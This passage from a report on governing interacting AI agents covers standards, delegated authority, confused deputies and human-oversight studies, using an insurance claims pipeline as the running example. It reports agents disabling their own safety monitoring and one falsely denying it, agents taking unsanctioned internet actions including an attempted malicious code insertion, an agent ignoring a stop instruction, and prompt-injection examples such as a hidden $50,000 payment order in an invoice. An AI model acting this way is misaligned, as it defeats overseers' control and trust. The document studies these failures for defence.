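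China's best-known document in this area is the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by a national standards committee in 2024 and updated to a second version in September 2025. It sets out risks and countermeasures for AI in general, so it counts here as guidance rather than a standard, even though a standards committee published it. Chinese organisations have also worked on technical specifications for connecting agents. These would meet the criterion of expressly covering interacting agents, but it is unclear how close they are to wide use, and a format for connecting agents would not by itself govern what the agents do.

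### OWASP's list and AIUC-1

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, is one of the few documents that identify failures between agents. Its risks include insecure communication between agents and cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others. The list suggests mitigations for each risk. Security teams can use it to plan tests, but it has no pass/fail criteria, and OWASP does not certify anyone against it.

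AIUC-1 is more demanding. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched this set of requirements for AI agents in 2025. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. In July 2026 AIUC sent the full text to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, with its *Response to Consultation*. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls. AIUC itself runs recurring technical tests, reviews the material and issues the certificate.

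It is debatable whether AIUC-1 is a standard. AIUC has published it and an auditor can check practice against it, but AIUC calls it a "private assurance standard", and Zeltser observes that the label rests on AIUC's own authority rather than on an external accreditation body. He also notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". A vendor can therefore choose what to call an agent and which of its agents to submit for certification. AIUC did, however, propose careful definitions of both "AI agent" and "agentic system" for the Financial Stability Board's glossary.

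Financial incentives are a bigger problem. AIUC writes the requirements, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. The auditors compete for repeat business from the companies they audit. According to a description of the process published by the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team also helps customers find and close gaps before certification. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

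AIUC's founders reply that they would bear the losses if certified agents failed, which gives them a reason to be strict. This argument seems right for large insured losses but weaker for everything else. If an agent wrongly refuses a thousand small claims and the customers never appeal, AIUC may never have to pay. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers could produce "correlated false confidence".

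AIUC's insurance business could eventually provide evidence about harm, because insurers record losses. But if AIUC insures only certified agents, its claims data will not allow a comparison with uncertified ones.

Applied to all of these documents, the six tests give the following picture.

| Document | Covers interacting agents expressly | Final | Testable requirements | Independent check | Widely adopted | Evidence of less harm |
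|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's multi-agent overlay | Yes, as a proposed use case | No | Not yet | No | No | None |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | Agentic systems; attacks only | No, a draft | No, a vocabulary | No | Too early | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Yes | Yes, for the organisation's processes | Yes | Among large vendors | None for multi-agent systems |
| European harmonised standards | No | Not as a complete set | Intended | Mostly self-assessment | Too early | None |
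| China's governance framework | Not its focus | Yes | No | No | Unclear | None |
| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | Yes | Yes | No, risks and mitigations | No | Common reference for security teams | None |
| AIUC-1 | In part | Yes, with regular revisions | Yes | Partly; AIUC has a stake | No, still new | None |

Every document in the table fails at least two of the tests. Those that deal most directly with interacting agents have no finished requirements to check, and the most independently checked document doesn't mention interaction between agents. A deployer who wants to cover interaction and also have independent checking has to combine documents, for instance by adding the inter-agent risks that OWASP lists to the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. This takes little extra work, but nobody has certified the combination as a whole.

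### One AIUC-1 requirement, from text to evidence

Suppose the insurer seeks a certificate for its assessment agent, which can pay claims of up to $5,000 without approval. Among other requirements, the insurer must meet D003, "Restrict unsafe tool calls", by having safeguards that stop the agent's tool calls from carrying out unauthorised actions, reaching restricted information or making decisions outside the agent's intended scope.

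AIUC divides this into controls that an organisation "should" have and others that it "may" have. Under the "should" controls, the agent can call only approved functions, software checks the details of each call before it runs, and the rate of calls and the size of transactions are limited. The organisation should also track all tool calls and watch for attempts to exceed the agent's scope. AIUC lists human approval for sensitive operations only as a control that the organisation "may" have.

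AIUC shows how these controls turn into evidence with a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. Adapted to the insurer, the auditor's file would contain roughly the following:

| Evidence | What the insurer could show |
|---|---|
| D003.1, tool authorisation | The configuration that lets the agent read policies and make payments, and rejects any payment without a valid claim number |
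| D003.2, limits | The setting that blocks payments above $5,000 |
| D003.3, records | A log of every tool call, including blocked ones |
| D003.4, human approval | A record of approvals, if the insurer chose this optional control |
| D004.1, outside test | A report by testers who tried to make the agent exceed its authority |

The outside test falls under a companion requirement, D004, and must take place at least every three months. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, a copy of the requirement with notes on typical evidence, specifies that the report must include the risks tested, the method, the findings and a timetable for fixes. For example, the testers might upload a repair invoice containing a hidden instruction to the agent to pay $50,000. If the software blocks the payment, the insurer has evidence that the limit works. Otherwise, the insurer must fix the fault, retest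 and record the remaining risk.

This improves on a principle because an auditor can check the configuration for a limit. But AIUC does not set the amount, so an insurer with a limit of $5,000 and one with a limit of $5 million could both produce the evidence. In AIUC's example, the institution, not the assessor, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

AIUC also leaves the method of enforcement open. Joshi and colleagues criticise a neighbouring requirement, B006, on unauthorised agent actions, because it specifies what organisations should control but not how to turn that into a decision each time an agent acts. Their prototype intercepts every tool call and every message to another agent, reduces it to the actor, the action and its target, and checks these against written rules outside the language model. The software refuses anything the rules do not permit. A permission can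 also carry a duty, such as telling the head of security after installing software. In preliminary measurements each check took under 10 milliseconds, so speed is not much of an objection. However, the prototype only simulates credential checks, and the team is still connecting it to production systems.

### What the audit would miss

Suppose the intake agent misreads a date and records a storm on 3 March as a storm on 3 February. The customer's policy lapsed on 1 March, so the storm wasn't covered. The assessment agent receives a complete, properly formatted record, finds that the policy was in force on the recorded date, and wrongly pays $4,000. All the evidence for D003 is still in order, because the agent used an approved tool, had a valid claim number and stayed under the limit, and the software logged the call.

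An auditor might catch this by following a claim from the customer's first message to the payment, but that depends on which agents the audit includes. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's description, organisations with several agents typically start with the riskiest, meaning those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. This is sensible on a limited budget, but it would lead the insurer to start with the agent that pays claims rather than the one that made the mistake.

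Limits on individual agents can also fail to limit the system as a whole. For example, a separate complaints agent might be allowed to make goodwill payments of up to $1,000. If a customer complains after their claim has been settled, the complaints agent, which cannot see the settlement, pays them again. Both agents stay within their own limits, but no limit covers their combined payments to one customer.

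Under AIUC's logging requirement, E015, organisations "should" log inputs, processing steps and outputs, but recording which agent delegated what to which other agent, and with what result, is only something they "may" do. An organisation could apparently meet the core of the requirement without being able to trace a claim across three agents, so its logs might not help much after something goes wrong.

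In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, Nugteren gives a much larger example of harm without a faulty component. Interacting trading algorithms once wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, though no individual system malfunctioned and the market soon recovered. The case shows why an audit that looks for a malfunction in each system can find nothing, even when the systems together cause harm. Because trading algorithms are not language models, it doesn't show how likely such a failure is among LLM-based agents.

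AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that an assessment may need to include sub-agents, the software that coordinates agents, and interactions between agents, and that tests should cover those interactions. Examples in AIUC-1 include having agents authenticate each other and preventing an agent from silently inheriting another's permissions. An insurer could therefore ask for an audit of the whole pipeline, and a buyer could insist on one. But the party seeking the certificate has a strong say in the scope, and a narrower audit is cheaper and easier to pass.

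Even an audit of the whole pipeline would not cover anything beyond the insurer's web form. AIUC suggests reassessing a system after a material change, including changes in the customer population and in interaction between agents. It is debatable whether customers starting to send personal agents would count as a material change, and the insurer might not notice that they had started.

### Is it too early to standardise?

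There are reasonable arguments for waiting to standardise how interacting agents are governed. Having many organisations do something the same way is useful once people know which way works, and for interacting agents they mostly don't. Few organisations connect agents across business functions, there is little evidence about which controls prevent failures between agents, and the Singapore Consensus describes the principles for multi-agent systems as still under research. Agents also change much faster than committees work, so a standard that takes 36 months to write could describe systems that nobody runs by the time it is published.

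A premature standard can also do damage. It may lock in controls that suited the pipelines of 2026, and companies that have paid to comply will be reluctant to reopen it. Most small deployers cannot afford to take part in the drafting, so the standard may favour the large vendors that can. Buyers who see a certificate may stop asking questions. On this view, organisations should rely on guidance for now, because it is easy to revise and buyers are less likely to mistake it for proof of safety.

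Only some standards depend on knowing which controls work. Organisations can agree on terms, on what a log records and on how to classify an incident before anyone knows the best way to prevent one. The lack of evidence about controls is a reason to standardise records early, because organisations will find it very hard to learn without that agreement. If one insurer files a date lost in a handoff under "data error" and another files it under "agent failure", nobody can count how often handoffs go wrong. AIUC proposed a minimum scheme to the Financial Stability Board that would record, among other things, the source of a failure, its consequence, how long detection took and which control limited the loss.

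Supporters of AIUC-1 can also reply, as the newsletter Resilient Cyber argues, that governance of agents should add to what organisations have already built rather than replace it. If so, much of a standard for agents would restate familiar practice on access and logging, and would not be premature. This argument is fairly convincing for a single agent's permissions, but less so for interaction between agents, because familiar practice assumes that messages from an authorised system are reliable enough to act on.

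Banks remain responsible for agents that their regulators' guidance doesn't cover, and buyers will want some assurance from their suppliers. If public bodies wait to set standards, private schemes will meet that demand, and their owners will choose the requirements.

A standard can be developed in less than three years and revised after publication. AIUC revises its requirements regularly, and in early 2026 it merged two of them into others. Certificates issued in different quarters may therefore not mean the same thing, so AIUC recommends that an assurance record state the version of the criteria.

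Early agreement on standards for vocabulary, records and the permissions of individual agents is useful even if some details turn out to be wrong. But the case for waiting to certify a *system* of agents as safe remains strong, because auditors have no accepted test for that. A more limited certificate could still help buyers if it listed which agents and links between them the auditors had tested and which they had not.

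## Identity and delegated authority

To enforce a $5,000 limit on the assessment agent's payments, the payment software must identify which agent is making a request and verify that the request came from that agent. It also needs a record of what the agent may do and a way to check whether whoever assigned the task had the authority to do so. Companies have handled these problems for employees and ordinary software for decades, and much of what they built also works for agents. It works less well when agents pass tasks to one another or when one agent serves several people.

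### Four terms that are easy to confuse

- Identity is which agent this is. The insurer might give every running copy of its assessment agent a separate number.
- Authentication is proof that the sender is the agent it appears to be, usually through a credential such as a secret key.
- Authorisation is what that agent may do, such as pay claims of up to $5,000.
- Delegation is the passing on of a task together with the authority to carry it out.

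Each of these can be in order while the next one fails. Suppose the insurer's payment software receives a message from "assessment agent 3". The insurer's register lists an agent with that name, so the identity is clear, but anyone who can send a message can type a name. Requiring a secret key helps only a little. NIST's *Back to the Future*, the August 2026 post that opened its series on agent identity, warns that a fixed key does not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can use it. Developers often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

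Suppose the sender really is assessment agent 3, and it requests a customer's medical file. Its key proves which agent it is, but the insurer authorised it only to read policies and pay claims. Software that checks only the key will release the file.

Finally, suppose agent 3 pays a $900 claim because the intake agent told it to. The payment is within agent 3's limit, so it passes every check on agent 3. But nobody gave the intake agent authority to order payments, so the delegation has failed.

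Employees often blur all four by giving an agent their own login. The insurer's records then show that the employee paid the claim, whether or not she knew about it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls this impersonation and argues for replacing it with delegation, in which the agent has its own credential and shows whom it is acting for. NIST also wants agents to have their own identifiers and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) uses the phrase "first-class identities" for the same idea.

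### A delegation chain from an employee to a payment

Suppose a claims handler wants to clear 40 storm claims. She asks a coordinating agent to check the repair invoices and pay the ones that are in order. The coordinating agent starts one sub-agent per claim, and each sub-agent uses the insurer's payment tool. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing the authority at every delegation and checking it again at every privileged action, meaning one that needs special permission, such as a payment. The authority might shrink like this:

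| Link in the chain | What it may do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | Read and edit every claim in her region; pay up to $5,000 per claim | While she has the job |
| Coordinating agent | Read the 40 storm claims; pay up to $2,000 per claim and $20,000 in total | Until Friday |
| Sub-agent for one claim | Read that claim; pay its $1,400 repair invoice | One hour |
| Payment tool | Make one payment of $1,400 to the repairer named on the claim | One request |

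In practice, the chain could work as follows:

1. The handler logs in and describes the job. The insurer's access system gives the coordinating agent a credential that names the agent, the handler and the limits.
2. The coordinating agent requests a narrower credential for the sub-agent. The access system refuses to include anything that the coordinating agent does not itself hold.
3. The sub-agent reads the invoice and asks the payment tool to pay $1,400.
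4. Before paying, the tool checks that the credential belongs to this sub-agent and that the claim, the payee and the amount all match. It also checks that nobody has withdrawn any of the permissions further up. If the handler lost her access at noon, a payment at two o'clock fails.

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction, the sub-agent may follow it, but the tool will reject the resulting request.

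As with the assessment and complaints agents, separate limits do not cap the total. Forty sub-agents that may each pay $1,400 could together pay out $56,000, exceeding the coordinating agent's own $20,000 limit even though each delegation follows the rule. To prevent this, the payment tool or the access system has to keep a running total for the whole chain.

It is also hard to narrow authority without knowing what the task will require. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, on which NIST collected comments in the spring, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". South sees a conflict between least privilege and approving a flexible agent's access in advance. This is a fairly small problem for the storm claims, since most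 of them need the same few steps. But an agent investigating why claims are rising might need almost any record in the company. The insurer would have to either give it broad access at the start or have someone approve a long series of requests.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf. In a multi-agent system, this happens when an agent without permission for an action asks an agent that has permission, and the second agent complies. The intake agent's $900 payment order was an example. According to Reid and colleagues, many kinds of process can have this problem, but agents built on language models are especially prone to it because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. In a variant, an agent that lacks a permission starts a sub-agent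 that has it.

The delegation chain above prevents the variant, because the access system won't give a sub-agent more authority than its parent has, but it doesn't prevent the original problem when the second agent already has its own permissions. The payment tool receives a genuine credential from an agent authorized to pay $900, so it accepts the request.

One way to prevent misuse of delegated authority is to limit what each agent may *ask for*. The intake agent may ask the assessment agent to assess a claim, but may not tell it to pay one. The assessment agent then decides on the payment using the policy and the evidence, and treats a line such as "the manager has approved this" as unverified text. This is more workable than forbidding agents from doing anything for a requester that the requester could not do directly, which would also block most legitimate services. Neither the customer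 nor the intake agent can make payments from the insurer's account, yet the assessment agent exists to pay valid claims that come from both.

Ordinary software can enforce part of this rule by accepting only certain types of request from each agent, but it cannot detect a false claim in a permitted request. If the intake agent forwards a forged invoice with a proper request to assess it, the assessment agent may still pay. Bad evidence is a different problem from missing authority and needs a different control, such as checking the invoice with the repairer.

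### When authority changes or ends partway through

An agent can lose authority partway through a task. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a company that uses a procurement agent to buy server hardware in an online marketplace, where each supplier has its own selling agent. The company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. During that time, the person responsible realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

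Suppose the price was $14,000. The company knew which agent it was using, and the agent had a genuine credential and authority to spend that amount when the negotiation began. The mistake was to assume the result of the first check would stay true. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent seek confirmation before committing, and that the marketplace add a cooling-off period in which the buyer can withdraw.

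A credential that expires quickly would also help, because the agent gets the new limit when it renews. If the credential lasts an hour, the agent can act on old authority for at most an hour. A check at the moment of purchase reduces this to almost nothing, but then no purchase can go through while the access system is down, which is awkward here because maintenance caused the delay. The prototype by Joshi and colleagues refuses any action when its check fails or times out. This seems right for a $14,000 purchase, though an agent that orders hospital supplies might need a fallback.

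The timing of the check matters too. Suppose the procurement agent offers $14,000 on Monday, the company cuts the limit below that amount on Tuesday, and the seller's agent accepts on Wednesday. If the marketplace treats an accepted offer as binding, a check on Wednesday comes too late because Monday's offer already committed the company. The company would need its agent to make offers that expire quickly or remain subject to confirmation.

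Authority can also outlast the agent that passed it on. Suppose the claims handler discovers that one repairer has been sending false invoices, and she shuts down the coordinating agent. A dozen sub-agents may still be running, each with a credential that is valid for another hour, and they keep making payments. Reid and colleagues recommend that a coordinating agent signal its sub-agents to stop when it stops. They also recommend limiting how long any agent can run and how many sub-agents can exist at once. The time limit stops sub-agents even if the signal is never sent, for example because the coordinating agent crashed.

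Stopping an agent does not withdraw its authority, so the handler needs to do both. If she only ends the coordinating agent's program, its permission to pay may remain valid in the access system, and the payment tool's check of the delegation chain will still pass. If she withdraws the permission, the tool refuses all further payments, even from sub-agents she doesn't know about.

The same problem occurs over months. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, describe hospitals where agents keep their identities and permissions after their original purpose has ended. They propose keeping a central register of agents and withdrawing each agent's credentials when it is retired. In their simulations, the full framework reduced incidents by 56 to 63% compared with no governance, but about 80% of the benefit disappeared if adoption stalled.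 They assumed all the probabilities behind these figures, so the results don't show what happened in any hospital. The recommendation is sensible even without the figures, because an unused credential has no benefit and could be stolen.

### What existing identity standards cover

NIST and South both think organisations should build on existing identity standards instead of creating new ones. Many of these standards, including OAuth, rely on tokens, small pieces of data that a program presents to show what it may do. The following table lists the standards that NIST, Booth and colleagues, and South discuss, and the gaps these sources describe.

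| Question | What carries over | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | SPIFFE issues identities to running software; SCIM creates and removes accounts across systems | An agreed description of an agent that sometimes works alone and sometimes for a user |
| Is it really that agent? | OpenID Connect carries proof of identity; DPoP makes a stolen token harder to use | A reliable way to tell a customer's agent from the customer |
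| What may it do? | OAuth issues limited permissions; Rich Authorization Requests make them more specific | Suitable limits for work that nobody can predict |
| Who passed the authority on? | OAuth lets a user delegate access to a program | Established ways to narrow authority along a chain of agents; Transaction Tokens are an emerging attempt |
| Whom does it serve? | Separate permissions for each user | A widely used protocol for an agent that a team shares |

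South judges that OAuth 2.1 works well inside one trust domain, such as a company's internal systems, while the user waits for the result. It may fall short when a task crosses organisations, runs after the user has left, or serves several people at once. The insurer's claims pipeline mostly fits the first case until a customer's agent gets involved.

The chain can also break when agents use tools. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside software, whose first version lacked authentication. MCP now uses OAuth, but this only covers access to the MCP server. The server must then log in to the tool itself, such as a customer database, and South found that this often relies on custom arrangements. If the server uses one powerful account for everyone, the database cannot distinguish a sub-agent allowed to access only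 one claim from an administrator.

Agents that operate a web browser click through pages as a person would. South warns that this bypasses the controls built into software interfaces. An agent with an employee's open browser session can do whatever that employee can do on the site.

Reid and colleagues are more optimistic about accountability. They write that mature standards already contain the technology to link an agent's actions to an accountable person, even when the agent serves several users. South, whom they cite, says that no popular protocol supports shared agents. Both can be right if Reid and colleagues mean records and South means permissions. The insurer can log which employee made each request, but it has no standard way to tell another company's software that an agent currently acts for three employees with different rights.

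NIST's work on these gaps is still at an early stage. Booth and colleagues proposed a demonstration project that would lead to a practice guide with worked examples. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that their paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which apply to agents as well as other software. But the proposed project covers agents inside an organisation and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which need rules shared between organisations.

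NIST and South both argue mainly from experience with earlier identity systems. That experience is good evidence that shared logins and permanent keys cause problems, which they have done for decades. It is weaker evidence that the newer standards will control long chains of agents, because few organisations have run such chains.

### Authority over information

An agent's permission to read information does not include permission to share it. For example, an assistant that serves a whole department may need salary figures to answer the HR director, but must withhold them from an engineer who asks the next question. The usual access controls do not prevent this disclosure, because the figures are already in the agent's context.

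Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on situations like this one. Each model controlled access to protected information under rules stating who could see what. Another language model played the users, who made both legitimate and forbidden requests. Some falsely claimed authorisation or tried role-play to get around the rules. The researchers scored each model on whether it kept information from unauthorised users and whether it still helped authorised ones. The second score is needed because a model could get a perfect first score by refusing everybody.

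The models violated privacy more as conversations went on, so a test with a single question would make an agent look safer than it is. Another test gave models conflicting instructions, such as a chief executive's order to halt a project and an engineer's request to continue it. The test specified how authority was ranked, but many leading models failed to apply that ranking consistently.

Yang and colleagues trace this partly to training, which usually presents all instructions as coming from a single user. The interfaces they tested had no separate slots for different people, so the researchers put everyone's messages in one slot and labelled each speaker. The model therefore receives the HR director's authority as a few words of text, much like an impostor's claim to be the HR director. Yang and colleagues describe the correct behaviour as doing the most good for all users within hard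 limits on disclosure. A model that receives only text may instead weigh those limits against being helpful, and an insistent user can then get it to disclose information it should withhold.

Reid and colleagues cite a leakage rate from earlier research by Mireshghallah and colleagues, in which models summarised meetings between several people. The summaries leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, even though the prompt contained explicit privacy instructions. Newer models may do better, and meeting summaries are a hard case because their purpose is to repeat what people said. But even a rate of about 10% would be far too high for medical or salary data.

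Information can also leak between agents before the system gives an answer. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested systems in which a coordinating agent gives tasks to worker agents, using 1,000 scenarios, five models and four fields of work. It examined final outputs, messages between agents and shared memory, and found that auditing only the final outputs misses most privacy violations. Some leaks may do little harm, for example if a worker agent receives a diagnosis it did not need and then shuts down. They matter more if the diagnosis stays in a shared memory that other agents read later.

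The simplest remedy is to give each person a separate context, so that the agent answering the engineer has never received the salaries. This works poorly when the task requires combining what people know. An agent that arranges a meeting has to use everyone's constraints, including one person's medical appointment, without revealing why that person is unavailable. For such cases, Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent work with placeholders, while ordinary software inserts the real values only for people allowed to see them. *Harness-MU* (2026) similarly enforces privacy and authority in the harness, without changing the model.

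Software of this kind can reliably withhold a salary field, but a hint about the salary in ordinary language is much harder to catch. Answers that an agent has assembled from several sources are harder still to control, and Booth and colleagues ask how to determine whether a user may see them. For example, an employee who learns the total salary of a two-person team can subtract her own to work out her colleague's.

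### Instructions and permissions

Permissions determine which actions an agent may take to carry out an instruction. ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

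An instruction can imply permission to take the steps it requires. An employee whose manager asks for a file may open the filing cabinet without asking again, and an agent that needed explicit approval for every step would be nearly useless. To decide how far an implied permission goes, it helps to ask whether the person who gave the instruction had the authority to take the step and, if so, whether they would have expected the task to include it.

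Suppose an engineer tells an agent to get a stalled overnight job running again, and the agent finds that the job runs if it switches off a monitor. If the engineer may restart jobs but not change the monitoring, she could not have given the agent authority to switch off the monitor, however it reads her instruction. If she also administers the monitoring, the agent's authority depends on whether she meant to allow this. Software cannot reliably determine what she meant, so it is safer to require explicit permission for a few powers, including changes to monitoring, logs and the agent's own permissions.

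Joshi and colleagues offer a way to write this down, using rules that include permissions, prohibitions, obligations and "dispensations", which release an agent from an obligation in stated circumstances. An agent required to keep its monitoring on would need a dispensation to switch it off, and a routine instruction is not a dispensation. The rules can also specify whose credential counts, so just saying that a message comes from the security team would not be enough.

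OpenAI could remove its agents' access to monitoring settings without first explaining their behaviour. If an agent's credentials do not allow it to change the monitoring, an attempt to do so fails whether it is deliberate or the result of a misreading. This protection is incomplete because, as NIST warns, even agents with strictly limited permissions may exploit a software flaw or find a forgotten credential. The false denial is also a reason to keep logs that an agent cannot edit, rather than rely on its own account of what it did or had permission to do.

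The opposite mismatch occurs when the software allows more than anyone intended. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. The test environment gave them more access than the task was meant to involve, so they didn't have to break out of it. The insurer could make the same configuration mistake, but the rate is little guide to how claims agents would behave, because cybersecurity tests encourage this sort of behaviour.

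A reader commenting on NIST's post objects that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. This is true, and so the assessment agent can pay the wrong person while staying within its limit. But permissions still limit how much the agent can get wrong, so the objection is a better argument for adding other controls than for abandoning permissions.

Permissions can also grow without anyone noticing. Joshi and colleagues describe agents in financial services that began by supporting human decisions. People then gradually relaxed the confirmation requirements and raised the limits, until the agents could take high-risk actions under rules meant for a cautious pilot program. If every permission had an expiry date, someone would at least have to decide whether to renew it.

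## Human oversight

Organisations largely rely on people to catch the mistakes that permissions do not prevent, and published guidance also asks for human accountability. Reid and colleagues define oversight as keeping agents' activity visible so that the people responsible can interpret it and intervene. By this definition, a claims officer who receives every log but cannot hold back a payment is not overseeing the agent.

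### Before, during and after an action

A person can check an agent's work at different times:

- Approval comes before an action. The assessment agent proposes a $4,000 payment and waits until a claims officer agrees.
- Monitoring happens while the agents work. The officer watches the current claims and interrupts if something looks wrong.
- Review comes afterwards. On Friday the officer reads a sample of the week's payments.

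Approval can prevent a wrong payment, but it also delays every correct one. Monitoring doesn't delay the agents, but the officer has to notice a problem in time. Review allows the most careful examination, but it happens after the money has been sent.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. Besides monitoring and review, the developers set limits in advance and worked out plans with the agent. Most people seem to mix these methods. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect running agents, 52.3% check the result at the end, 50.5% set limits beforehand, and 40.2% let agents run with little monitoring.

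### Does a human approver keep the system under control?

The case for relying on approval goes roughly like this:

1. The approver sees everything that matters about a proposed action.
2. She understands what she sees.
3. She has time to judge it.
4. She can stop the action.
5. So she will stop harmful actions, and the system stays under control.

The conclusion also depends on a fifth premise, that an approver who can judge an action actually does so. The four stated premises are plausible for one agent that takes a few simple actions a day, but they become less plausible as agents are added.

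The first difficulty is seeing the error. The approval request for the storm claim that the intake agent misdated would show a February date, a valid policy and a payment of $4,000, and nothing in it would look wrong. To find the error, the officer would have to open the customer's original message, which is the work the intake agent was supposed to save her. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that you can't really see what sub-agents are doing or which instructions they are using.

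Even a single agent's request for approval can fail to explain what the action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a set-up script permits whatever code the script contains.

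A decision is harder to understand when the reasoning behind it is spread over several agents. Reid and colleagues point out that no single log holds all of it, so the officer would have to read three logs and work out what each agent knew at the time. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may not match what it then does, though they still consider it one of the best tools available. A sensible-looking process can also mislead people. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. An agent that checks the policy, checks the invoice and then pays has followed a reasonable process even if it started from the wrong date.

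An officer who refuses a payment stops only that action. The agent may try to reach the same goal by another route, which is why Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to let users reject a whole approach. Another agent may also have already told the customer that the claim succeeded. An instruction to stop may fail too, so withdrawing the agent's credentials is more reliable. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop.

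### How many approvals can two people handle?

Whether approvers have enough time is mostly arithmetic:

load = agents × approvals per agent per hour × minutes per approval ÷ (60 × reviewers)

At a load of 1, the reviewers are busy every minute of the hour. Suppose the insurer has 2 reviewers and runs 20 agents, each agent requests 6 approvals an hour, and each approval takes 3 minutes. The requests need 20 × 6 × 3 = 360 minutes of review an hour, and the reviewers have 120, so the load is 3. Either the queue grows by 80 requests an hour, or the reviewers spend one minute on each request instead of three.

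If software sends only a tenth of requests to people, the load falls to 0.3. But those requests will tend to be the difficult ones. If they take ten minutes each, the load rises to 1, and a queue forms whenever several arrive together. These numbers are illustrative, and a real insurer would have to measure its own.

The number of agents may not be fixed, since a coordinating agent can start sub-agents without human approval. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for the AI company Anthropic, writes that reviewing every command from coding agents becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

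The formula does not account for how attentive reviewers are, so it counts the fortieth approval of the day the same as the first.

### What approvers catch and miss

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias, or over-trust in a system's output, in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It notes that the size of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after many approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this in users of its coding agent, Claude Code.

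*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier that checks each action before it runs blocked 89% of the same commands.

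Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and an engineer protecting her own company's database would probably do better. The low stakes don't obviously explain the fall within sessions, because they were just as low at the start. But testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest anyway.

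*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined errors that are harder to spot. Each of 36 participants completed six programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

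A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether she has missed something, and the time she spent is a better one. Participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they caught a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. This is a correlation, but it suggests that reviewers who speed up to get through a long queue will miss more.

A visible failure made participants more careful, though apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defect was in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the true drop could be much smaller.

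People can do considerably better than Anthropic's 13.6%. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. The session was short and the requests described each action in plain language, which may explain much of the difference. The two figures also measure different things, because some of Yan's seven actions were harmless. For example, most participants allowed the assistant to phone the airport, and they may have welcomed the call.

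In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, participants were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised the agent. However, they had to divide their attention between the agent's plan and its actions on the screen.

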